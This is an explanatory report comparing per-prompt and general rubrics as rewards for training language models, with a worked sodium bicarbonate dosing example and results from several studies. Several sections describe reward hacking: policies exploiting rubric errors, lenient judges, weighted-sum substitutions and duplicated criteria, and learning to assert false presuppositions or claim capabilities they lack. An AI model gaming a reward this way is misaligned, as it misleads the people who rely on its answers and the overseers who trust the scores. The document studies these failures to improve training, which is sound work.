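# Per-prompt rubrics and general rubrics as rewards for training language models

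## What is a rubric reward, and how do general and per-prompt rubrics differ?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently, and *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of how rubrics are used with language models, traces the idea to educational assessment. In large language model training, a rubric reward is the score one model gives another model's response after checking it against a rubric.

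Developers use rubric rewards when no program can check the answer. A program can check a maths problem by comparing final answers, and code by running tests. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and a reward strengthens what worked. Wolfe recounts in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that reinforcement learning with rewards based on such checks drove much of the recent progress in reasoning models. Advice to a patient or a literature review can't be checked so simply. Many different answers can be good, each in several respects, and somebody has to specify what those respects are.

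A general rubric is one fixed list of criteria used for every prompt. A per-prompt rubric, which many papers call "instance-specific", is a list that a model or an expert writes for a single prompt. Either kind is called a checklist if every item is a yes/no question. The choice between general and per-prompt rubrics largely determines whether the grader or the rubric's author has to know the right answer, and therefore which mistakes a model can learn to exploit.

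### The training loop

Two models take part. The policy is the model in training, and the judge (many papers say "verifier") is the model that grades its responses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set up the loop in a form that later papers reuse or modify. One round goes like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a set of about 20,000 medical or scientific questions.
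2. The policy, in their case Qwen2.5-7B (an open model with seven billion parameters), writes 16 different responses to it.
3. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, grades each response against the rubric, which yields a reward between 0 and 1.
4. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses like the high scorers become more likely.

The policy receives only the prompt, not the rubric. Over about 300 updates, its behaviour shifts towards whatever scores well.

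For the fourth step, Gunjal and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward for all responses to the same prompt, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The next round starts with newly sampled responses.

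*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the main alternative, DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Its update raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, most strongly where the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order.

Rubric scores can be used in either DPO or GRPO. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a DPO method called checklist feedback, in which the policy writes two responses per prompt, a judge scores both against a checklist, and the higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one in the pair. Only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item are used for training. The judge finishes scoring before DPO training begins, whereas in GRPO it scores the policy's newest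 outputs at every step, so the policy can learn to repeat a response that scored well by accident.

### From verdicts to a number

The usual way to turn a rubric into a reward is a weighted average. For a prompt *x*, a response *y* and a rubric of *k* criteria,

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j* and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts a prompt with seven criteria on the same scale as a prompt with twenty. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation.

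Papers differ in how they score faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives each fault a negative weight and credits the response with the weight's absolute value when it avoids the fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts points when a fault occurs, divides the total by the sum of the positive weights only, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

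In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its importance labels and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to tune weights, and the judge can give a low rating because of a single failure. However, it is impossible to see afterwards which criterion affected the score, a drawback that *The Rules of the Game* also notes.

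### One question, graded twice

Gunjal and colleagues give an example from their medical data. A 50-year-old man weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is far too acidic), with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? According to the reference answer, the calculated amount is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but he should not get it all at once, so the recommended dose is about 150 mEq as a partial correction.

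A language model wrote seven criteria from the question and that answer. The paper assigned the weights below by category for training. The last column shows the grades for an imagined response that does the calculation, recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out most of the patient's blood values.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | Essential | 1.0 | yes |
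| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the reduced dose | Important | 0.7 | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 | Important | 0.7 | no |
| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | no |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall, in positive form | 0.9 | yes |

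The weights add up to 5.3 and the response collects 4.3 of them, so its reward is 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. (If the pitfall counted as a deduction instead, the sum would be 3.4/4.4, or 0.77.)

For comparison, the same paper includes a general rubric that applies four equally weighted criteria to every prompt. The response should have no factual errors or hallucinations that could mislead the user. It should answer all essential parts of the question in enough detail. It should avoid padding and repetition, and it should give the user practical information they can act on. Our response probably meets all four criteria and scores 1.0. A stricter judge might decide that it lacks detail because the blood values are missing, which would lower the score to 0.75.

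For the first response, the two rubrics differ only in that the general one gives a higher score. Suppose a second response applies the formula, shows the arithmetic and tells the doctor to give the full 780 mEq. The per-prompt rubric, read strictly, gives credit only for the formula, so the response scores 1.0/5.3, or 0.19. Under the general rubric, the score depends on whether the judge has the medical knowledge to recognize that the full dose is dangerous. If it does, it fails the response on correctness and usefulness and gives it 0.5. Otherwise, it treats the response as a short, complete, practical answer and gives it 1.0. The per-prompt rubric includes the medical knowledge in its text, so a much weaker judge can apply it.

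The seven weighted criteria also give a finer score than the four equal ones, with 34 possible values instead of five. GRPO updates the model using differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so a prompt provides no training signal when all 16 responses get the same score.

The general rubric, however, covers factual errors and padding anywhere in the response, while the bicarbonate rubric covers neither. With the pitfall stated in positive form, every criterion in the bicarbonate rubric is presence-based, meaning a response meets it by including something. The rubric has no absence-based criteria, which a response would meet by avoiding something or by being correct throughout.

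Per-prompt rubrics are also harder to proofread. A general rubric with four criteria takes about a minute to read, whereas the medical dataset has 20,166 rubrics with about 155,000 criteria in total.

### Between the two kinds

Methods differ in how much the grading standard depends on the prompt. Many fall between a fixed list and a completely separate list for each prompt, or beyond either end.

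The simplest option is rubric-free judging, which uses no list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained a baseline this way, with a judge that scored overall quality from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("excellent"). This report later uses rubric-free judging as an outside check on rubric-trained models. The next option is a fixed list, such as the four criteria above. A constitution is also fixed, but it consists of broader principles, such as harmlessness or honesty, that a model applies to every input. Some rubrics cover a whole domain, such as all medical questions, and stay fixed within it.

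Some per-prompt rubrics include a universal criterion, a fixed item that the developers add to every list. Checklist feedback uses one that requires the response to address the request directly, stay on topic, and match the request's tone. Its developers added this item after early runs produced overviews of a response instead of the response itself. The *Rubrics as Rewards* lists contain only prompt-specific criteria. In some other designs, a generator rewrites the criteria during training based on what the policy has started to produce.

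Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe this range in probability notation. A constitution is a prior distribution over criteria, *P(R)*, fixed before anyone has seen a prompt. A per-prompt rubric is one draw from, or one estimate of, the distribution given the prompt, *P(R | x)*. They note that few systems do Bayesian updating, so the notation is best read as a way to classify rubrics. It also makes clear that a per-prompt rubric is usually a single guess at what matters for that prompt, and that the same generator could have produced a different list on another attempt.

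### A short history

Fixed principles came first. Shan and Shao credit Constitutional AI (2022) with pioneering the use of written principles to guide a model's feedback on another model's outputs. UltraFeedback (2023) has a judge rate every response from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty), then averages the ratings. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* objects that all such schemes assume a fixed set of criteria can be comprehensive.

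Per-prompt rubrics were first used to test models. HealthBench (2025) is a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Within months, per-prompt rubrics were also being used as rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* used language models to write the rubrics and trained on them with GRPO, while checklist feedback used checklists written for 130,000 user instructions and trained with DPO. Both reported better models than those trained with their fixed-criteria baselines.

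By 2026, commercial developers were using the practice. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the developers only partly document them.

### Where reward hacking enters

A rubric score is a proxy reward. Training maximises it in place of the intended quality, which nobody can compute. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the quality does not.

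Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal account of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this is possible only if one of the two reward functions is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical threshold, under which a policy is hacking if it earns less true reward after optimising the proxy than the policy it started from. Work on rubrics tends to use the term "reward hacking" more broadly, including cases where quality stops improving but doesn't fall. Researchers can't measure true quality directly, so they use a reference judgement, which is a stronger or independent assessment that plays no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, use a panel of three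 frontier models from different companies.

Their paper also gives the most useful way to divide the causes. If the training judge and the panel grade the same response against the same rubric and disagree, the rubric cannot be the cause. If strong judges with the rubric rate one model higher and strong judges without it rate another higher, the rubric is probably badly designed. It may be missing an item or contain a bad one, and these problems need different repairs.

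A coverage gap is an aspect of quality that no criterion checks. A response that meets all seven bicarbonate criteria could still score 1.0 even if it also made a false claim about another drug and ran to ten pages.

A rubric error is a criterion that is wrong, vague, irrelevant or weighted with the wrong sign. The bicarbonate rubric may contain one. Gunjal and colleagues say in a footnote that pitfalls are phrased positively, so that meeting them earns points, but the printed item begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If a grader reads this literally and awards 0.9 points for meeting it, the sensible response above drops to 3.4/5.3, or 0.64, while the same response without its warning scores 0.81. Other errors come from reading the prompt too superficially. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks to "improve my Spanish".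 A rubric based on a literal reading of that phrase rewards lists of beginner vocabulary, regardless of what the context indicates about the user's level.

A judge error occurs when the judge marks a sound criterion wrongly. The fourth bicarbonate item requires the steps to 780 mEq and then the reduced dose. A judge that checks only for the multiplication will mark the item as met, giving 0.7 points to the response that recommends the full dose. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, finds that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting what they should reject. A policy under training can learn to repeat the mistakes that earn this undeserved credit.

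The last two are hard to tell apart in practice. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a cautious response that gets full credit under an underspecified criterion without answering the user's question. The fault could lie in the criterion's wording or in a judge that applied it too leniently.

Another weakness of the weighted sum is that a response can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. If the response that scored 0.81 replaced its 150 mEq recommendation with a vague remark that the first dose should be smaller, it would lose 1.0 in criterion weight. It could regain 0.7 by reciting the blood values and 0.3 by commenting on the base deficit, and would score 0.81 again without giving the doctor a dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that optimisation will favour such substitutions, because a sum gives each criterion a fixed weight however hard it is to meet. Its medical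 experiments recovered a third of the quality lost in training by putting the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, into groups and rewarding a group only when all its criteria were met. A general rubric has the same weakness: a complete, concise and practical-sounding answer with the wrong dose can keep three of its four points.

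## How are per-prompt rubrics written, and what errors do they contain?

A training set of 20,000 prompts needs 20,000 rubrics. Physicians wrote the 5,000 in HealthBench, but developers who train on rubrics usually have a language model write them. The methods differ mainly in whether the model is given only the prompt or also a correct answer or examples of good and bad responses. That choice affects how good the criteria are and what kinds of errors they contain.

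### Five ways to write a rubric

The simplest method is direct prompting, in which a developer gives a language model the user's prompt and asks it for a list of criteria. This needs no other data, but *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* warns that the criteria may just restate parts of the instruction.

That paper proposes a candidate-based method, which starts with flawed answers to the prompt from four small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). A much larger model then reads the answers and lists all the ways a response could fail, giving each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. One user in the dataset asked how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service. The checklist covers whether the text explains this (weight 100), flows logically (90), describes several effects (80), leaves out irrelevant information (75) and is concise (75).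 The user didn't ask for a concise answer, but a model is more likely to list concision after reading rambling answers.

Gunjal and colleagues instead give their generator both a question and a reference answer. It writes 7 to 20 criteria (7.5 on average), each with a title, a one-sentence description, a category and a weight. The instructions require every criterion to make sense to a non-expert without outside information. One of their example criteria names the scan that best detects ureteric stones, so the judge doesn't have to supply that fact.

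Contrastive methods base rubrics on the differences between better and worse responses in pairs that a person or model has already ranked. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model write "hard rules" for requirements stated in the prompt and "principles" for unstated qualities. If the user wants a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs, the length limit is a hard rule and avoiding unnecessary elaboration is a principle. The same model then judges the pair with the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model picks the lower-ranked response. This filter is fairly weak because, with only one pair per prompt, a rubric that gives no guidance would still pass about half the time, and a bad criterion can survive if the others outweigh it. The researchers then train a smaller generator on the surviving rubrics, and in use it sees only the prompt.

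*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a model analyse the responses before the rubric is written. The model assesses each response on whichever dimensions seem relevant, such as logical consistency or safety, and must quote the passage behind each remark. A second step condenses the differences between the responses into a few rules. In one example, the user wants an executive summary of a company's website, and the longer of the two responses breaks off mid-sentence. The first rule in the rubric is that the summary must be complete. This rule picks out the right response, but few people would think of it from the prompt alone, and it would not separate 16 complete responses from a policy in training. The paper tests CDRRM only on choosing between pairs of responses.

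Finally, experts can write the rubric. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently write 2 to 10 yes/no criteria each for a prompt, without seeing any responses. They include needs that the user only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. A senior reviewer merges the two lists and keeps only what both support. The team then looks for contradictions, overlaps and criteria with no basis in the prompt, and tries some of the rubrics on real responses. Most rubrics end up with four to six criteria.

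### Does the method make a difference?

The checklist paper compared direct and candidate-based lists on InFoBench, a set of 500 instructions. The researchers rated the lists for 50 of the easier instructions, and GPT-4o rated the lists for all 500 without being told which method had produced them.

| Quality (%) | Manual check: direct | Manual check: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based |
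| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness (covers most relevant aspects) | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomicity (one requirement per item) | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Objectivity | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Naturalness (follows from the instruction) | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Preferred overall | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

Both checks favour candidate-based lists overall, but their trends on comprehensiveness point in opposite directions, although the paper describes them as consistent. The atomicity scores are more worrying, because people found many items in the direct lists that bundled several requirements, while GPT-4o found almost none. The two samples differ, which may explain part of the gap, but GPT-4o seems to overlook bundled items. If so, a developer who relies on a model to proofread rubrics would miss them too.

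The researchers also trained the same policy on each kind of list. On FollowBench, a benchmark of instructions with several constraints, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3% with candidate-based lists and to 72.8% with direct ones. On InFoBench, the two kinds of list did about equally well (84.1% and 84.3%, up from 78.1%). On IFEval, whose constraints a program can check, direct lists seem to have made the policy slightly worse. The paper gives the average score with direct lists as 76.9%, but the four scores it reports average 75.8%, compared with 77.3% before training and 78.6% with candidate-based lists. The paper mentions moderate variance on IFEval, so the drop below the starting point could be noise.

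The choice of model to write the rubrics seems to matter less than whether it sees a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers, trained a policy on each set, and tested the policies on HealthBench-1k, a set of 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. Scores ranged from 31.1% with Qwen-32B-Instruct to 34.2% with GPT-4o, and rubrics from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than those from the 32-billion one. Giving o3-mini reference answers raised the score of the policy trained on its rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%, a larger gain than the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst of the six models.

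The researchers also removed parts of the rubrics to see which mattered. Policies trained with and without the pitfall criteria both scored 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The range of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weights. The researchers suggest that the pitfall criteria made no difference because a model struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make. The wording of the pitfalls, discussed below, may be another reason.

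CDRRM tests the effect of contrastive rubrics more cleanly than OpenRubrics does. An 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 76.4% on three tests of agreement with preferred responses when it had no rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained without the contrastive analysis, and 85.8% with rubrics from a generator trained with it. In OpenRubrics, the average rose from 57.7% to 70.1%, but Liu and colleagues had trained both the generator and the judge, so the gain can't be attributed to the rubrics alone.

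### Rubric errors and what they teach a policy

A policy is unlikely to memorise one bad criterion. Gunjal and colleagues trained for 300 updates with a batch size of 96, which is enough to use each of the 20,000 prompts only once or twice. An error in a single rubric therefore changes the policy only slightly. Errors shape its behaviour when many rubrics contain the same kind of error, so the cause of an error matters as much as its content.

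One cause of rubric errors is a faulty prompt. A question in the science dataset asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers", probably a misspelling of emulsifiers, could affect solubility. The reference answer, a single sentence about ethanol and benzene, ignores the word. The generator nevertheless wrote a criterion, categorized as important, that requires the response to explain how immulcifiers modify solubility and give an example. With the paper's category weights, this criterion is worth 0.7 of 5.3 points. A response that answers everything else and asks what the user meant scores 0.87, while one that confidently describes how immulcifiers work can score 1.0. If this happens across enough prompts, the policy learns to accept whatever a question presupposes.

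Zhang and colleagues found similar errors in rubrics for real user prompts. One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked for the rate. Another user wanted Java code to convert SQL database queries into MongoDB queries in "all the cases". The expert annotators considered this unrealistic, so their rubric required the response to say so and define a supported subset. The model-written rubric required the code to handle all cases and to use a particular software library that the user hadn't mentioned. With that rubric, the judge rejected a response that was honest about its limits and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything.

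Other errors come from the reference answer. In the bicarbonate example, the recommended first dose of about 150 mEq is an essential criterion, worth a full point. The reference answer gives a calculated total of 780 mEq and describes 150 as "prudent", but doesn't show how to get from 780 to 150. A doctor who preferred a different partial dose and a repeat blood test would lose nearly a fifth of the score. A judge with only the rubric has no reason to question the number. The policy never sees the rubric, so it can't learn the number by reading it. But it can learn from many such criteria to commit to one precise figure, because a range or "it depends on the next blood test" gets no points.

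The bicarbonate pitfall, which a response can meet by leaving the warning out, is part of a wider problem with the sign of pitfall criteria. The boric acid pitfall says that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a constant for ionic compounds determines the solubility of a covalent acid. A response meets that one by avoiding the mistake. No single scoring rule works for both:

| Pitfall | If meeting it earns points | If meeting it costs points |
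| --- | --- | --- |
| "Does not mention the risks…" | Rewards leaving out the warning | Penalises leaving out the warning |
| "Must not incorrectly assume…" | Rewards avoiding the mistake | Penalises avoiding the mistake |

The paper prints both pitfalls with a weight of −1 but scores pitfalls at +0.9 in training, relying on the positive phrasing described in its footnote. Yet the instructions for medical rubrics require every pitfall to describe a fault, beginning with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". If the generator followed these instructions and nobody reworded the results, explicit aggregation would reward the policy for leaving out warnings and for recommending the wrong thing. The error would recur across the medical dataset, which contains 20,215 pitfalls, about one per rubric. A judge that sees the whole rubric with its labels might work out what each pitfall is meant to do.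 Confusion about the sign could also help explain why removing the pitfalls made no difference, although the paper doesn't test this.

Overlapping criteria are easier to miss because each looks fine on its own. One bicarbonate criterion rewards explaining that a partial correction avoids the complications of overcorrection (0.7), and the pitfall, read as intended, rewards mentioning the risks of overcorrection (0.9). A single sentence can earn 1.6 of the 5.3 points, more than stating the correct dose earns. Liu and colleagues tested for redundancy in an existing rubric dataset, where most rubrics had at least seven criteria. They deleted up to three criteria at random from each rubric and retrained the judge, and its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points from 95.65%. Duplicates are mostly harmless when a judge compares two responses, but a weighted sum rewards the same statement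 more than once, so a policy can learn to dwell on it.

Model-written criteria also tend to be strict about things that don't matter. Zhang and colleagues scored each criterion for how rigid it was and how necessary it was to the user's request. The lowest category of necessity contained 17.9% of the models' criteria and 10.1% of the experts', and the most rigid category contained 12.8% of the models' and 7.7% of the experts'. A policy trained on such rubrics learns to add details that users didn't ask for, because some rubric will probably require them.

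### How far model-written rubrics fall short of human ones

RubricBench measures the gap by changing only the rubric. A judge predicts which of two responses people preferred, first with no rubric, then with one it writes itself, then with the experts' rubric. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 1,147 pairs are deliberately hard. In many of them, the worse response looks better because it is much longer, better formatted or more confident.

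| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Expert rubric (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Expert rubrics added 22 to 28 points for all seven judges that Zhang and colleagues tested. The stronger judges gained about as much as the weak ones, so better reasoning alone doesn't seem to produce better criteria. Sampling more rubrics didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. But Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with just two of the experts' criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

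Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing on the experts' list. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is misleading, because a criterion can be sensible even if no expert thought of it. Still, the low recovery rate means that the models often missed what the experts considered essential. The automatic rubrics did worst on safety prompts, where judges using rubrics from most of the methods picked the preferred response in only 25% to 39% of pairs, well below chance. Judges using the expert rubrics, which spelled out when a response should refuse, picked it in around 90%.

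Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, found that good criteria don't require human insight into each prompt. They asked a model what distinguished the better response from the worse one in a large set of ranked pairs, and collected the answers in a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. The system also generated near-miss responses to find gaps in the bank. A small network learned which criteria to use for which prompts and how to weight them. For a new prompt, the system picks six criteria without seeing the responses. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge throughout, this method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% for rubrics written by experts.

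Much of the improvement comes from the weights. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy dropped to 64.3%. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, by contrast, removing the importance labels did no harm. This may be because a generator estimated those labels one prompt at a time, while the selector learned its weights from tens of thousands of comparisons.

The experts' rubrics have errors too. They led to a different verdict from the shared bank on 27% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. In one case, a user needed a short email saying that they had no partners yet, but the experts' completeness criterion favoured a longer draft full of topics the user hadn't asked for. In another, a user wanted a self-introduction polished, but the bank favoured a list of suggestions over the revised text because it had no criterion for whether the response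 had done the task.

These results don't show that expert rubrics train better policies, because neither paper used its rubrics in training. Gunjal and colleagues did train on rubrics and found no advantage for expert ones. Their policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench-1k, against 35.9% for the one trained on rubrics o3-mini wrote with reference answers, even though the test itself used physicians' criteria. The reference answers probably explain some of the difference from RubricBench's results, since its generators had only the prompt. RubricBench also consists of pairs chosen to mislead a judge, and it's unclear how many comparisons in a training run are that difficult.

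Even on ordinary comparisons, a poor rubric can be worse than none, because it diverts the judge from things that would otherwise have affected its verdict. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% on three general preference benchmarks without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it had written itself.

### Which errors does a general rubric avoid?

A general rubric contains no facts about any particular prompt, so it can't repeat a garbled word or turn a debatable dose into a requirement. It can still have criteria that overlap or have the wrong sign, but these mistakes are easy to find in a list of four. Reading the medical dataset's criteria once, at 15 seconds each, would take about 645 hours. Checking them would take longer, because it involves judgments such as whether 150 mEq is the right dose.

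A general rubric avoids these errors by leaving the medical knowledge to the judge, but the judge may then make some of the same errors.

A mistake in a general rubric also affects every prompt. One of the four criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* requires actionable information that meets the user's practical needs. This makes sense for a patient, but someone asking why boric acid dissolves in ethanol only needs an explanation. If the judge fails every response on that criterion, the criterion doesn't affect training, because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. But if the judge passes responses that add laboratory tips, they gain a quarter of the total score. The policy would get the same reward for advice on every theoretical question and could learn to add advice to every response.

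Some errors in per-prompt rubrics cancel out because they are unrelated, such as a debatable dose in one rubric and a debatable diagnosis in another. But one generator working from one set of instructions wrote all 20,166 medical rubrics, so its habitual errors recur throughout them. If the "Does not mention" pitfalls reached training with the wrong sign, they would combine the disadvantages of both kinds of rubric: as with a general rubric, one mistake would be repeated on thousands of prompts, and as with per-prompt rubrics, it would be scattered among more criteria than anyone will read.

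The practical remedy is to proofread what the rubrics share. The instructions to the medical generator fit on a page, and a reader can see the conflict with the footnote there without opening any rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* uses a shared bank of roughly 1,000 criteria, only 86 of which were active by the end of training. A person could check those 86 in an afternoon, though the learned weights and the choice of criteria for each prompt would still need testing.

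## Do per-prompt rubrics train better models than a general rubric?

Researchers have tested this by training one copy of a model with a general rubric and another with per-prompt rubrics, then comparing the two. The experiments cover medical and science questions, everyday instructions, research plans, peer reviews and tool use. Per-prompt rubrics usually produce the better model, but the lead ranges from nothing to about twelve points. In most of the experiments, the two training runs differed in more than the rubric.

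### Medical and science questions

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using either their four-item general rubric or one of several sets of per-prompt rubrics. They used GRPO throughout, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the models trained on medical questions on HealthBench-1k, and those trained on science questions on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. An earlier version of their paper gives the scores below, where ± is the standard deviation over four test runs.

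| Reward in training | HealthBench-1k (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (Qwen2.5-7B as released) | 8.2 | 30.3 ± 2.9 |
| Rubric-free rating | 24.9 | 34.1 ± 1.0 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 ± 3.5 |
| General rubric, explicit aggregation | 24.7 | 34.9 ± 3.7 |
| Per-prompt rubrics by o3-mini, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 ± 5.0 |
| Per-prompt rubrics by GPT-4o, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 ± 2.0 |
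| Per-prompt rubrics by o3-mini, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 ± 4.1 |
| Per-prompt rubrics by GPT-4o, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 ± 1.9 |

On HealthBench, the best policy trained with per-prompt rubrics beat the policy trained with a general rubric by 7.2 points, and the general rubric was no better than a plain rating from 1 to 10. But the per-prompt run combined its criteria by implicit aggregation, while the general-rubric run used explicit aggregation. When both use explicit aggregation, the lead falls to 0.9 points with o3-mini's rubrics and 5.1 with GPT-4o's. Switching these per-prompt rubrics to implicit aggregation added 5.5 and 2.1 points respectively, so the aggregation method mattered about as much as whether the criteria were specific to the prompt.

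The confused pitfall criteria described in the last section may explain part of this, since pitfalls with the wrong sign would do more harm under explicit aggregation. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the explicit comparison understates what well-written per-prompt rubrics could do.

The results on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, are much less clear. Both policies trained with explicit per-prompt rubrics scored below the general-rubric policy, and both trained with implicit ones scored above it, by 1.8 and 3.8 points, which is about the size of the standard deviations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model, scored 36.0% without any of this training. The advantage over rubric-free rating also changed between versions of the paper. Gunjal and colleagues reported relative improvements of up to 28% on HealthBench and 13% on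 GPQA-Diamond in the earlier version, and 31% and 7% in the version published at ICLR 2026. The GPQA-Diamond results matter despite the noise because it is the only test in the study that doesn't grade responses with rubrics.

The general rubric may have lost on HealthBench simply because its judge didn't know the answers. In the reference-answer row, a judge that compared each response with a reference answer, and had no rubric, trained a policy that scored 31.6%, almost as good as the best per-prompt policy at 31.9%. The per-prompt rubrics were also written with access to the reference answers, but the judge using the general rubric didn't see them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of missing answers from the effect of general criteria.

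### Separating the rubric from the reference answer

A second experiment by Gunjal and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, with and without reference answers and with and without per-prompt rubrics, and again tested on HealthBench-1k:

| | No rubric (%) | Per-prompt rubric (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reference answer | 23.9 | 32.0 |
| With reference answer | 31.7 | 35.9 |

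The judge reads the reference answer in the bottom left cell. In the bottom right cell, only the rubric writer reads it, and the judge gets its content through the criteria.

Adding a rubric raises the score by 8.1 points without a reference answer and by 4.2 with one. Adding a reference answer raises it by 7.8 points without a rubric and by 3.9 with one. The two seem to give a fairly weak judge some of the same information about what a good response contains, but using both still scores higher than using either alone.

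In this table, a rubric written without a reference answer was about as useful as the answer itself, which makes such rubrics valuable to a developer with 20,000 prompts and no reference answers. The rubric leads by 32.0% to 31.7%, but what appears to be the same set-up scores 32.4% in another of the paper's tables, so a difference of 0.3 points is too small to mean anything. Gunjal and colleagues read the result more generously, writing that "even the weakest RaR variant significantly surpasses" rating against a reference answer. "RaR" is their name for rubric rewards, and the weakest variant is the rubric written without a reference answer.

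Most of the gain from rubrics written without reference answers seems to come from breaking the judgement into specific points, rather than from a stronger model's medical knowledge. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rubrics, the policy scored 31.9%, almost the same as with o3-mini's. A model that small is unlikely to have more medical knowledge than the judge, GPT-4o-mini, yet a policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's unaided ratings scored only 23.9%. Reference answers alone don't guarantee a good policy, since training the model to imitate the experts' answers directly gave 20.4%, the lowest score of any method in the experiment.

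The general rubric also did better here than in the main medical run. The earlier version of the paper reports 29.0% for it in a related ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method at a time), again after training on the 3,500 HealthBench prompts. This suggests that, of the 12 points between a plain rating and a per-prompt rubric based on a reference answer, roughly five come from having any list of criteria, even a general one, three from making the criteria specific to the prompt, and four from giving the rubric's writer the answer. These numbers come from different tables, and the full per-prompt rubrics score 35.9% in one and 37.2% in the other, so each figure could be off by a point or more. Still, making the criteria prompt-specific seems to contribute less than the overall gap would suggest.

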